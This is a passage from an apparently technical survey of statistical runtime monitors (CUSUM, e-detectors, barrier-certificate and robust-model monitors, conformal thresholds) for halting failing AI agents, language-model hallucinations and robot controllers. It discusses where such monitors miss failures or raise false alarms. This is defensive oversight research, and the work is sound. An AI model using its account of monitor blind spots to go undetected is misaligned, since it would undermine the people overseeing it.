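The reset also means that Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In betting terms, a gambler whose wealth falls below 1 is topped up to 1, and with enough top-ups even a losing strategy eventually reaches any target. Each return to zero gives another chance for a false alarm. At h = 3.0, three flags in a row are enough to raise one, and an endless healthy stream is certain to produce three in a row at some point.

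### What the threshold guarantees

A CUSUM that uses the correct likelihood ratio and alarms at threshold h has an average run length (ARL) of at least e^h steps before a false alarm. A threshold of ln 20 limits the false-alarm rate to 5% per run in the one-boundary test, but in a CUSUM it guarantees only that the first false alarm comes after an average of at least 20 healthy steps.

The true ARL is often much longer. In the flag example, it is about 240 steps at h = ln 20, which is still too short to keep false halts within a 5% limit. On 20-step tasks, CUSUM with that threshold halts 6.1% of healthy runs, while the one-boundary test halts 2.1%.

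If runs have a maximum length of m steps, a bound on the per-run rate is available:

P(false alarm within m steps) ≤ m/e^h

With m = 400 and a limit of 5%, e^h must be 400/0.05 = 8,000, so h = 9.0. The alarm then comes about 9.0/0.154 = 58 steps after the failure begins, whether it begins at step 1 or step 300.

CUSUM is therefore slower than the one-boundary test when the failure begins early. The two are about equally fast when the failure begins after about 50 healthy steps, and CUSUM is faster when it begins later.

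The bound is also quite loose. For the flag example, a standard approximation for high thresholds gives an ARL of about 115,000 steps at h = 9.0, so only about 0.3% of healthy 400-step runs would trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold to about 6.2 would raise that rate to close to 5% and cut the delay to about 40 steps. To lower it this way, the designer has to know how flags are distributed in healthy runs, including how they depend on one another.

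### Lorden's and Moustakides's results

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, credits Lorden with the first theory of change detection that treats the time of the change as unknown rather than random. Lorden measured a monitor by its average detection delay under the worst possible change time and the worst possible data before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that occurs when W is at zero.

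*Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As the required ARL grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest possible among monitors with at least that ARL approaches 1. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any ARL.

Both results assume that the observations are independent and that the designer knows their distribution before and after the change. Under those conditions, the smallest possible delay is approximately

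ln(ARL) / (average increment per failing step)

This formula is accurate only for very long ARLs, though some authors treat it as a strict minimum. For an ARL of 8,000 in the flag example, it gives 58 steps, but a CUSUM whose true ARL is 8,000 takes only about 40.

Knowing both distributions makes detection much faster. With a guaranteed ARL of 498, CUSUM needs about 40 steps, while the backward confidence sequences in the previous section, which don't assume a particular failing rate, needed about 112.

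The optimality results also concern the ARL rather than the per-run rate, so they don't show that CUSUM has the best detection rate among monitors that halt at most 5% of healthy 400-step runs.

### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, extend CUSUM to cases where the designer can't write down a likelihood ratio. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M that satisfies, for healthy data and any stopping time,

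expected value of M at stopping ≤ expected number of steps until stopping

An e-process has the constant 1 on the right-hand side instead. The evidence in an e-detector can therefore grow during a healthy run, but by at most one unit per step on average.

The guarantee holds because the monitor stops when M reaches 1/a, so the expected value of M at stopping is at least 1/a, and the expected number of steps must be too. The bound for runs of m steps has a similar proof. If the monitor stops at the alarm or at step m, whichever comes first, the expected value of M is at most m, so by Markov's inequality M has reached 1/a with probability at most m × a.

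To build an e-detector, the designer starts a new e-process at every step and adds them all up. In the betting picture, the gambler stakes one new unit before each step and leaves all the earlier bets running. After t steps the gambler has paid in t units, and in a healthy run the bets are worth no more than that on average. If each bet multiplies its stake by the same factor at a given step, the total follows the recursion

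M = factor × (M + 1)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which is nearly as old as CUSUM. CUSUM takes the largest of the e-processes instead of their sum, which gives M = factor × max(M, 1). The largest can't exceed the sum, so CUSUM has the same guarantee.

The factor can be the bet from the section on e-processes, 1 + L(X − 0.1), provided healthy runs meet the same condition. Mixtures work here too, since the average of several e-detectors with different stakes is also a valid e-detector.

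Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the maximum when the designer must use the threshold 1/a, because the sum reaches it at least as early and has the same guarantee. With a threshold of 20 in the flag example, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has an ARL between 20 and 63 steps, compared with about 240 for CUSUM, so it wastes less of the false-alarm allowance.

As an example, Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing basketball margins from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement was at most −1. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

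### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

An e-detector becomes an e-process again if the gambler divides a single unit in advance among all possible starting times, instead of staking a new unit at every step. The total staked never exceeds 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a, even in an endless healthy run. Shin and colleagues mention this option in a remark and note that later starting times get smaller shares, so the delay in detecting a failure grows with the logarithm of the time before it.

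Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, develop this version and give starting time s a share proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²). The table applies these shares to the flag example, with both flag rates known. It gives the approximate number of failing steps before an alarm:

| Healthy steps before the failure | One-boundary test | CUSUM, h = 9.0 | Shared stake |
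|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 58 | 23 |
| 50 | 57 | 58 | 69 |
| 100 | 95 | 58 | 75 |
| 200 | 171 | 58 | 81 |

The one-boundary test and the shared stake both keep false alarms to 5% however long the run lasts, while CUSUM does so only up to step 400. If the agent starts failing after 2,000 healthy steps, the shared stake takes about 100 failing steps to raise an alarm and the one-boundary test takes about 1,530. The shared stake is a good choice when runs have no fixed maximum length, since it takes only four extra steps if the agent fails from the start.

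Saha and Ramdas mainly aim to handle cases where the designer knows neither the healthy nor the failing distribution. Their method computes the evidence against every distribution that might describe an unchanging run, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the lowest of these values reaches the threshold. One version of the method guarantees an ARL, and another limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Under certain conditions, both detect a change with nearly the smallest possible delay if it comes late enough.

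The monitor then detects change rather than failure. An agent that fails in the same way from step 1 never changes, so the monitor has no reason to halt it. A healthy agent may change a great deal when it moves from reading files to writing code, so the monitor may halt it. The version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm has an infinite average delay, because a run could follow the failing distribution from the start. Such a run never changes, so the monitor must, with high probability, raise no alarm during it. The monitor therefore still has some chance of never raising an alarm after a real change to that distribution.

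### When the increments are wrong

CUSUM works because the average increment is negative in healthy runs and positive in failing ones. If the designer misjudges what failing runs look like, the average can be negative in failing runs too.

If the designer expects flags on 30% of failing steps but the real figure is 15%, the average increment during failure is 0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.251 = −0.049. W keeps falling back to zero, and only a chance cluster of flags can carry it to the threshold, just as in a false alarm. At a threshold of h = 9.0, this takes well over 1,500 steps on average, so most failing runs under a 400-step limit would finish without an alarm. Raising h by one multiplies the average wait by about 1.45, whereas at the expected 30% flag rate it adds only six or seven steps.

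Better increments speed up the detection of faint failures, but a CUSUM designed for a 15% flag rate still needs about 730 steps to catch these runs at h = 9.0. Underestimating how often healthy steps are flagged causes false halts. If the true rate is above about 19%, the average increment is positive and the monitor will halt nearly every long healthy run.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, work out the general pattern. They study agents that store the answer to a chain of reasoning and reuse it until the underlying facts change. Many such systems keep a score for each stored answer, raise it after a success, lower it after a failure, and discard the answer when the score is too low. If the score has a ceiling, the rule is a CUSUM turned upside down. Its delay depends on the average increment after the change, where A is the average number of uses before the system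 wrongly discards a good answer:

| Average increment after the change | Delay grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Positive | ln A |
| Zero | (ln A)² |
| Negative | a power of A |

A rule that weights successes and failures equally is optimal for detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 95%. If a change in the facts raises the rate only to 25%, this rule's average increment is still negative after the change. The likelihood ratio for this smaller rise gives one failure the weight of about seven successes. With A at about 160,000, a rule with these weights takes 41 uses to detect the change, and the equal-weight rule takes about 230. With A at three million, they take 54 and about 700 uses.

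With scores that have no ceiling, successes from before the change can outweigh later failures, as with the e-process at the start of this section. Zhou and colleagues calculate that two rules modelled on existing agent-memory systems have chances of at least 50% and 89% of never discarding the outdated answer for the rise from 5% to 25%. In their experiment with questions about edited facts, these rules left about half of 156 outdated memories in use at the end, compared with 2% for a likelihood-ratio CUSUM.

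### Falling rewards in reinforcement learning

An older study shows how much correct weights matter for learned controllers. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) trained agents in simulation to balance a pendulum, make a two-dimensional cheetah run, and make a humanoid walk. They then changed the environment, for example by increasing the cost of movement or changing gravity, and tested how soon different monitors detected the fall in rewards.

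These rewards violate the assumptions behind the optimality theorems. In the cheetah task, rewards hundreds of steps apart are correlated, and their variance changes during an episode. In the pendulum task, the variance at one step can be 100,000 times the variance at another, so a monitor that weights every step equally mostly measures noise.

Greenberg and Mannor's test uses the covariance between steps, estimated from thousands of recorded episodes, and gives less weight to noisy steps. To set the thresholds, they simulated healthy sequences of 30 or 50 episodes by resampling whole recorded episodes, which preserves the dependence within each episode. They chose thresholds that gave a false alarm in 5% of these sequences. On new healthy data, the false-alarm rates were close to 5% for all the tests, including CUSUM.

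When the penalty for movement rose, the weighted tests detected every case, usually within a few episodes, while CUSUM and a test of the average reward had very poor detection rates. In the pendulum task, the test of the average reward missed the change even when the penalty tripled.

The weighted test did badly when a longer pendulum lowered some rewards but slightly raised the most heavily weighted ones. Running it alongside two standard tests, with thresholds adjusted for all three, gave reasonable results in every scenario.

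### Catching the start of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer from a language model. Each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, and the failure begins at the first token of a passage that the source documents don't support. The test data are 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked such passages, and 943 of the answers contain at least one.

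The monitors read 33 measurements per token, including the probability the language model gave it. Itkin compared several ways of turning these measurements into an alarm, with thresholds set so that all of them had the same ARL. The table gives the average delay in tokens for the hallucinations that each monitor caught, with the share caught in brackets:

| Monitor | ARL 50 | ARL 100 | ARL 200 |
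|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network, no CUSUM | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |

A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed, unrelated measurements also had the wrong increments, and it took about 41 tokens to detect the failure, longer than the simple linear score.

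At an ARL of 100, replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one accounted for about two thirds of the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear score cut another 4.5 tokens. The recurrent network's further gain was within the margin of error.

The fastest monitor at that ARL also caught the fewest hallucinations, so its short delay partly reflects which cases it caught. When Itkin counts each miss as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delays rise to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is about as long as the average hallucinated passage, so many alarms would come after the false statement is complete.

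These thresholds are also far too loose for a monitor that ends runs. The answers average about 120 tokens, so an ARL of 100 is shorter than the average answer. If false alarms were independent, about 70% of clean answers would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the scores change slowly and false alarms cluster. Itkin estimates that limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require a rate of about 1 per 10,000 tokens, a hundred times stricter than an ARL of 100.

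The delay formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens at an ARL of 100. This is only a rough guide because the formula assumes independent observations and a long ARL. The gap between this minimum and the actual delay depends on how much information the score provides per token. For a CUSUM on any score, the delay is roughly ln(ARL) divided by that amount. The recurrent network's score provides 0.78 units per token, compared with an estimated 3.5 in the measurements themselves. Recalibrating the scores recovered at most 12% more, and adding measurements of how far repeated answers contradicted each other brought no clear improvement.

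### A CUSUM on agent telemetry

Dubey built a CUSUM monitor for agents that needs no examples of failure. It uses an echo-state network, which is a recurrent network with fixed random connections and a trained output layer. The network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's output text, the agent's uncertainty and the tool it calls. The monitor keeps a separate sum for each of these three measurements. Large prediction errors increase the corresponding sum, and the monitor raises an alarm when any sum crosses the threshold.

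Prediction errors are not likelihood ratios, so the e^h bound doesn't apply. Dubey instead set the threshold using the monitor's highest value in each of a set of healthy runs, aiming for false alarms in 5% of them.

The full collection has 2,823 agent runs. In 1,002 of them, Dubey deliberately caused a failure at a known step, for example by corrupting a tool's output or trapping the agent in a loop. The comparison was with a monitor that judges each step separately by its statistical distance from healthy steps. The advantage of the echo-state monitor depended on how many steps remained after the failure began:

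| Steps left after the failure began | Gain in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

This is expected of a method that accumulates evidence. The same effect explains most of a difference between two agent models. The monitor caught 57% of failures with a Qwen model and 38% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the Qwen runs typically ended eight steps after the failure began and the Gemini runs four. Among runs with similar time left, the rates were 56% and 53%.

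The monitor did not transfer from one agent to another. Dubey calibrated it on Qwen 2.5, then applied it to Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A designer would therefore need fresh healthy runs after changing the model, and probably after changing the tools or the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are).

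Failures that occurred naturally were also much harder to catch. Of 30 runs at a high temperature without deliberate interference, 11 failed. Seven of these ended without an answer, three contained made-up counts and one mixed in irrelevant material. The monitors caught one of the three runs with made-up counts, and overall they distinguished failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance. Even after recalibration for the higher temperature, they raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the results from deliberately caused failures are probably too optimistic.

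Dubey also compared the monitor with simple deterministic checks. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs:

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Echo-state monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

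Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which biases these results in the checks' favour. On 120 new runs with the checks unchanged, the totals alone caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

The checks need no threshold or sample of healthy runs, so changing the model doesn't invalidate them. On Llama 3.1 they caught all 110 failures without recalibration, with no false alarms in ten healthy runs. But someone has to know in advance which calls a task requires and how its answer follows from the results. The checks also can't detect a tool that returns a plausible but wrong number, because the agent's total will agree with it.

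## Monitors for agents whose correct behaviour is specified

Like Dubey's checks, an e-process can work without a sample of healthy runs. If healthy behaviour satisfies a known mathematical condition at every step, the designer can derive the bets from that condition alone, and the false-alarm limit still holds. The condition can come from a safety certificate, a model of the environment or an agreed policy. In 2026 researchers published monitors based on each of these sources and tested them on simulated control systems, games, grid worlds and a robot arm, but not on language-model agents that run commands or edit files.

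### Learned barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is never negative
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state
- from any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value

By Ville's inequality, the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe is then at most the value of B at the start.

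Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give a one-variable example. The state x is safe while it lies between −1 and 1, and it moves according to

next x = (0.5 + 1.5u) × x × (1 − x²)

where u is a fresh random number between −1 and 1. The certificate is B = x². The square of the random factor averages 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never above x². From x = 0.4, B is 0.16 and its expected next value is 0.113. The certificate therefore guarantees that a run from 0.4 stays safe with probability at least 84%. (In fact it always stays safe, since x can never move beyond 0.77 in either direction.)

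For harder systems, designers often train a neural network to serve as B. The third condition may then fail in states that the training data did not cover, or because the environment has changed since. The monitor takes that condition as its null hypothesis. At each step it multiplies its wealth by

1 + L × (change in B)

This is the bet from the section on e-processes, with the change in B in place of X − 0.1. Since B cannot fall below zero, the stake L can be as high as 1/B.

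With the largest stake, L = 1/B, the wealth is the current B divided by the starting B. This "direct" rule depends heavily on where the run starts. In the example, a run from x = 0.4 raises an alarm at the 5% level only if B reaches 0.16 × 20 = 3.2. B is below 1 everywhere in the safe region, so the alarm cannot come before the run leaves that region.

Cao and colleagues propose an adaptive stake equal to the sum of past changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, with each change losing 8% of its weight per step. Apart from this discount, it is the aGRAPA formula. The stake is zero when the weighted sum of changes is negative. Without the discount, the sum of changes would equal the current B minus the starting B. If B fell from 0.20 to 0.05 and then climbed back to 0.15, the sum would still be negative, so the monitor would place no bets during the climb.

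They compared the two rules on four systems, with 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. Two systems had valid certificates, the example above and an oscillator. In the third, they pushed the same oscillator at random from step 100 onward, which invalidated its certificate. The fourth was a different oscillator with a neural controller and a neural certificate that was wrong from the outset. The permitted false-alarm rate was 5%:

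| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate from any starting state, direct / adaptive | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5%, direct / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable example | Valid | 4.8% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Oscillator with pushes | Invalid | 100% / 92% | 18% / 82% |
| Neural controller | Invalid | 69% / 96% | 24% / 79% |

The direct rule works well only from the few starting states where B is very small. Mixtures of fixed stakes did no better. In a comparison that used a stricter threshold early in the run, the mixtures exceeded the 5% alarm rate from at most 22% of starting states, while the adaptive rule did so from 78% or more. Fixed stakes keep losing wealth while B falls, whereas the adaptive rule stops betting.

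The stricter threshold is one of a family of thresholds that change over the run. In the main setting, the threshold starts about 55 times higher than usual and falls to 20 by the last step. This reduces early false alarms, but it can delay detection and never speeds it up. In the opposite setting, the threshold starts at about 7.4 and rises to 20, so alarms come earlier, but the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 13.6%. Cao and colleagues prove that if a fixed schedule drops below 1/a at any step, its false-alarm rate exceeds a for some valid wealth process.

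They chose the early-alarm setting for a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They trained one certificate for each of three tasks on 20 fault-free runs, then introduced faults such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. An alarm locked the arm's joints. Without the monitor, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. This fell to 19 with the early-alarm setting, compared with 40 with a constant threshold and 65 with the stricter early threshold. Some of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

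None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. Training also does not ensure that a certificate is valid, even for fault-free runs. If it is invalid for those runs, the guarantee does not limit how often the monitor halts them.

### Certificates for progress and for continuous time

In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to any certificate that sets an upper limit on the expected change in a function of the state. A barrier certificate sets this limit at zero. A negative limit requires the function to decrease steadily on average, which can guarantee that a system eventually reaches a target.

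In the running example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 or slips 0.01 back with probability 1/4. The certificate is the remaining distance, which must shrink by at least 0.005 per step on average. Partway along, a hill makes slips more likely. The monitor's score is +0.75 for a slip and −0.25 for a forward step. This is the same bet as in the flag example, with slips as flags and a healthy rate of 0.25.

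This score relies on the robot moving exactly 0.01 per step. If the designer knew only that the distance cannot go below zero and that the permitted change is never positive, the monitor could test only whether the robot was moving backward on average. A hill that halved the robot's progress would violate the certificate, but the monitor would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. So even with a valid specification, detection can depend on knowing how far the system can move between observations.

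In continuous time, the certificate limits the rate of change at every instant, but the monitor samples the state only at fixed intervals. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore compare the change over each interval with an upper bound on the total change the certificate permits. If that bound is too loose, the monitor can miss a violation. They also assume that a system leaving the monitored region stays at its exit point, so that the next observation shows the exit.

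Their guarantee covers failures that begin late. The probability is at most a that an alarm comes before the first interval in which the expected change exceeds its limit. The guarantee does not restrict alarms after that first violation, however brief or small, so an alarm can count as correct even if it comes after a temporary fault has ended.

Like the shared stake in the previous section, the monitor keeps part of its starting unit in reserve and funds new bets at regular intervals. It sets each stake from past scores, which it can weight equally, by how recent they are, or by how close the system's state was to its current state. The table shows how many of 50 simulated runs each version detected, with the median delay in observations in brackets where at least half the runs raised an alarm:

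| Fault | Observations in violation | Equal weights | Recent steps | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Frequent bursts of water into a tank | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Feedback controller 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Feedback controller 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

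In the building and the tank, the certificate fails only in some states and holds on average over the run. A monitor that pools all states therefore detects no violation, while one that uses past observations from similar states can limit its bets to times when the system returns to the states where the certificate fails. For the weakened feedback controller, every observation violates the certificate, but a 5% weakening is too small to distinguish from noise in most runs.

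Across 48 test settings with neural controllers, the version that uses nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, and the other two did so in about 11%. These alarm rates can't be read as detection rates because the true share of runs with a violation is unknown. The delays in the table would rule out this monitor for a 20-step task, though a building's heating system can supply thousands of observations.

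### Models that allow a range of probabilities

A designer may have a model of the environment instead of a certificate. A model learned from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong, so a monitor that tested the model's exact probabilities would eventually raise an alarm over trivial errors. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) therefore use robust models, which allow a set of probability distributions for each next step. A bet is valid if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the set.

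In the paper's example, an agent moves left or right along a line. In the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the agent slips the opposite way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%.

Suppose the suspected success rate for moves to the right is 95%. The closest allowed rate is 85%, so the monitor bets with the likelihood ratio between the two. A success multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 and a slip multiplies it by 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. The expected multiplier is 1 if the true rate is 85% and lower at every other allowed rate. If the true rate were 95% and the agent always tried to move right, the wealth would reach 20 after about 59 steps. If the suspected rate were inside the allowed range, such as 80%, it would also be the closest allowed rate, so the ratio would be 1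 and the wealth would not change.

This construction is called the reverse information projection. A simpler one, scaling, divides any preferred payoffs by their highest expected value under an allowed distribution. With an earlier family of bets, the projection raised the alarm sooner than scaling in 77% of runs and later in 5%, although scaling detected more runs in total. With the bets that Kurečka and colleagues propose, the two methods were barely distinguishable.

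They also prove that betting can match any valid monitor of such a model, in that some test supermartingale raises an alarm at least as early on every run the model allows. This is consistent with the earlier example, where healthy runs had flag rates of either 10% or 50% and no test supermartingale could detect a rate of 30%. A robust model lets the probabilities change freely from step to step within a set that has no gaps, so a model that allowed both 10% and 50% would also allow 30%, and there would be no violation to detect.

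The remaining choice is what the bets depend on. On a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chose left 90% of the time, the average number of steps to an alarm was:

| What the bets use | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|
| Known wind (an ideal reference) | 130 |
| The agent's position and direction of movement | 350 |
| Only the model's predicted probability of each outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and action | 2,100 |

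The wind is the same everywhere, so separate estimates for every cell waste data. Using only the predicted probabilities is worse, because the monitor then cannot distinguish moves to the left from moves to the right. If the agent chose both directions equally often, it would slip in 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left. The average is 25%, exactly the centre of the model's range, so the monitor would never detect the wind.

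Kurečka and colleagues then ran 925 test cases in 23 environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps per case. In all 148 cases where the model was correct, fewer than 5% of runs triggered an alarm. For the incorrect models, they counted only runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their method, which spreads its wealth over 300 betting rules, missed 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% for the monitor based on predicted probabilities and 21.5% for the one with separate estimates. In the grid worlds, adding the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs their method detected.

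### Departures from an agreed strategy

When several agents interact, the specification may concern how they choose their actions. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) first considers agents that play the same game repeatedly. The null hypothesis is that they are playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could raise their average payoff by switching to another action while the others keep playing as before.

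The monitor keeps one account for each player and each action that player could take. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it multiplies the account after each round by

1 − L × (payoff received − payoff that action would have earned)

In equilibrium, the difference is never negative on average, so no account grows on average. If switching would gain a player 0.1 per round, the best stake against the worst case is L = 0.1. This gain is not known in advance, so the monitor averages the wealth over all stakes from 0 to 1.

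With two players and two actions each, there are four accounts, and an alarm at the 5% level requires one of them to reach 4 × 20 = 80. For a gain of 0.1 per round, the best stake takes roughly 875 rounds to get there in the worst case. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the mixture's average delay is at most about 10,200 rounds.

They also give a rule that raises an alarm at least as early. With four accounts, it raises an alarm when one account reaches 80, two reach 40, three reach 26.7 or all four reach 20. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong accusations among all accusations, instead of the chance of making any wrong accusation. An operator who halts the whole system at the first alarm loses nothing by using this rule, because the average of the four accounts is at least 20 whenever it triggers. If every player is in equilibrium, the probability of this is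 at most 5% by Ville's inequality. The weaker guarantee matters only when the operator wants to know which player deviated.

The method assumes that the monitor can calculate what each action the agent didn't take would have earned, which may require a model of the environment. It also assumes that each round is an independent draw from one fixed strategy. Gauthier and colleagues motivate the work with agents that keep learning, but such agents would violate this assumption even before their behaviour became a problem.

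In games where the situation changes with the players' actions, checking for an equilibrium would require knowing how the whole game would have gone under other strategies. Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether each agent follows a given policy, which specifies the probability of each action in each state. The bet is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the chosen action under a suspected alternative policy divided by its probability under the given policy. With n agents, the threshold is n divided by a.

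For small deviations, the delay again grew with the inverse square of the deviation, both in a simple soccer game on a grid and in a predator-prey chase. In the chase, the monitor was given a description of pursuit, but not how often the predator pursued the prey instead of moving at random. An unforeseen kind of deviation might not increase the wealth at all.

### Violated specifications and harm

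In all these methods, an alarm is evidence that the specification no longer holds, which can happen without any danger. Cao and colleagues tested two invalid certificates, one for a neural controller and one for a pushed oscillator. Under the stricter early threshold, the two had nearly the same alarm rate, 47% of all runs, so an operator who saw only the alarms could not have distinguished the two systems. When nobody stopped the runs, 43% of those with the neural controller left the safe region, but none of those with the oscillator did.

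The hill robot is another harmless case. At the mildest setting, the steepest part of the hill reduces the robot's progress by a quarter. This violates the certificate, but the robot still moves toward its target on average and arrives somewhat later. On the robot arm, a constant push of 10 newtons triggered alarms in 15 of 30 runs, although the arm stayed within the workspace in all 30 runs without the monitor. Halting reduced completed tasks from 12 to 10.

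The right response depends on what has gone wrong. For the pushed oscillator, retraining the certificate removed every alarm without any change to the system. For the neural controller, Cao and colleagues retrained both the certificate and the controller, and the share of runs that left the safe region fell from 43% to 0.04%. A wrong simulator, a changed environment and a faulty agent can all increase the monitor's wealth in the same way, so someone has to investigate before deciding what to fix. Halting in the meantime is sensible if it causes little disruption and is safe, as it usually is for an arm with locked joints but may not be for a vehicle.

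Harm can also occur while the specification holds. A valid certificate with a starting value of 0.16 allows up to 16% of runs to become unsafe, and a run that becomes unsafe by chance provides no grounds for an alarm beforehand. The specification may also omit something the operator cares about. Four of the 30 fault-free arm runs failed their task without an alarm because the certificate covered only the workspace.

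A Nash equilibrium can be the outcome an operator wants to avoid. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player nothing. Mutual defection is the equilibrium, so the monitor would not raise an alarm however long it lasted. If both players cooperated in every round, each could gain 0.4 by defecting alone, and at the 5% level the mixture would raise an alarm in round 19.

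## Thresholds calibrated on whole successful runs

Without a specification, a designer can still learn what healthy behaviour looks like from past successful runs, and needs no examples of failure. The monitor's score can be almost anything that tends to rise when an agent is failing, such as a CUSUM, a verifier's suspicion score or a measure of how unfamiliar a robot's camera images look. The designer replays the runs, records the scores and picks a threshold that few of the runs exceed. Dubey set the threshold of the echo-state monitor this way.

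### One number from each run

With a constant threshold, a monitor raises an alarm during a run if and only if the run's highest score exceeds the threshold. The designer can therefore reduce each past run to its highest score, which accounts for every check in the run.

Suppose the designer has 99 successful runs and will accept false alarms in 5% of healthy runs. They sort the highest score from each run and set the threshold at the 95th smallest, which leaves four above it. If these runs and a new healthy run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally probable, the new run's highest score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

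Statisticians call this method split conformal prediction. For n past runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) gives the position of the threshold, counting from the smallest score, as

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The added 1 stands for the new run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a study of robot monitors, leaves out this correction and treats its error level as approximate. With 99 runs the omission makes no difference, but with ten runs and a 5% limit the corrected formula gives position 11, which does not exist. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score.

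A Bonferroni correction would need far more data. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves that either method keeps the error for a whole run within the limit, but with 50 steps and a 5% limit, Bonferroni allows each step an error rate of only 0.1%. By the formula above, a threshold that strict needs at least 999 past runs.

### How sure the operator can be of the 5%

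The 5% false-alarm rate in the example is an average over possible draws of both the new run and the 99 old ones. An operator normally calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so if the 99 runs happened to have unusually low scores, the threshold is too low and the false-alarm rate stays above 5% for every later run.

If ties between scores are negligible, the true false-alarm rate follows a known distribution, however the scores are distributed. In the example, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and the true rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and a 5% chance of being above 9%.

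An operator may prefer a threshold whose true rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. If a threshold had a true rate of exactly 5%, the number of calibration runs above it would follow a binomial distribution with 99 trials. The probability of at most one run above it would be 3.9%, and of at most two, 12%. The designer therefore sets the threshold at the second-highest score, so that only one run exceeds it.

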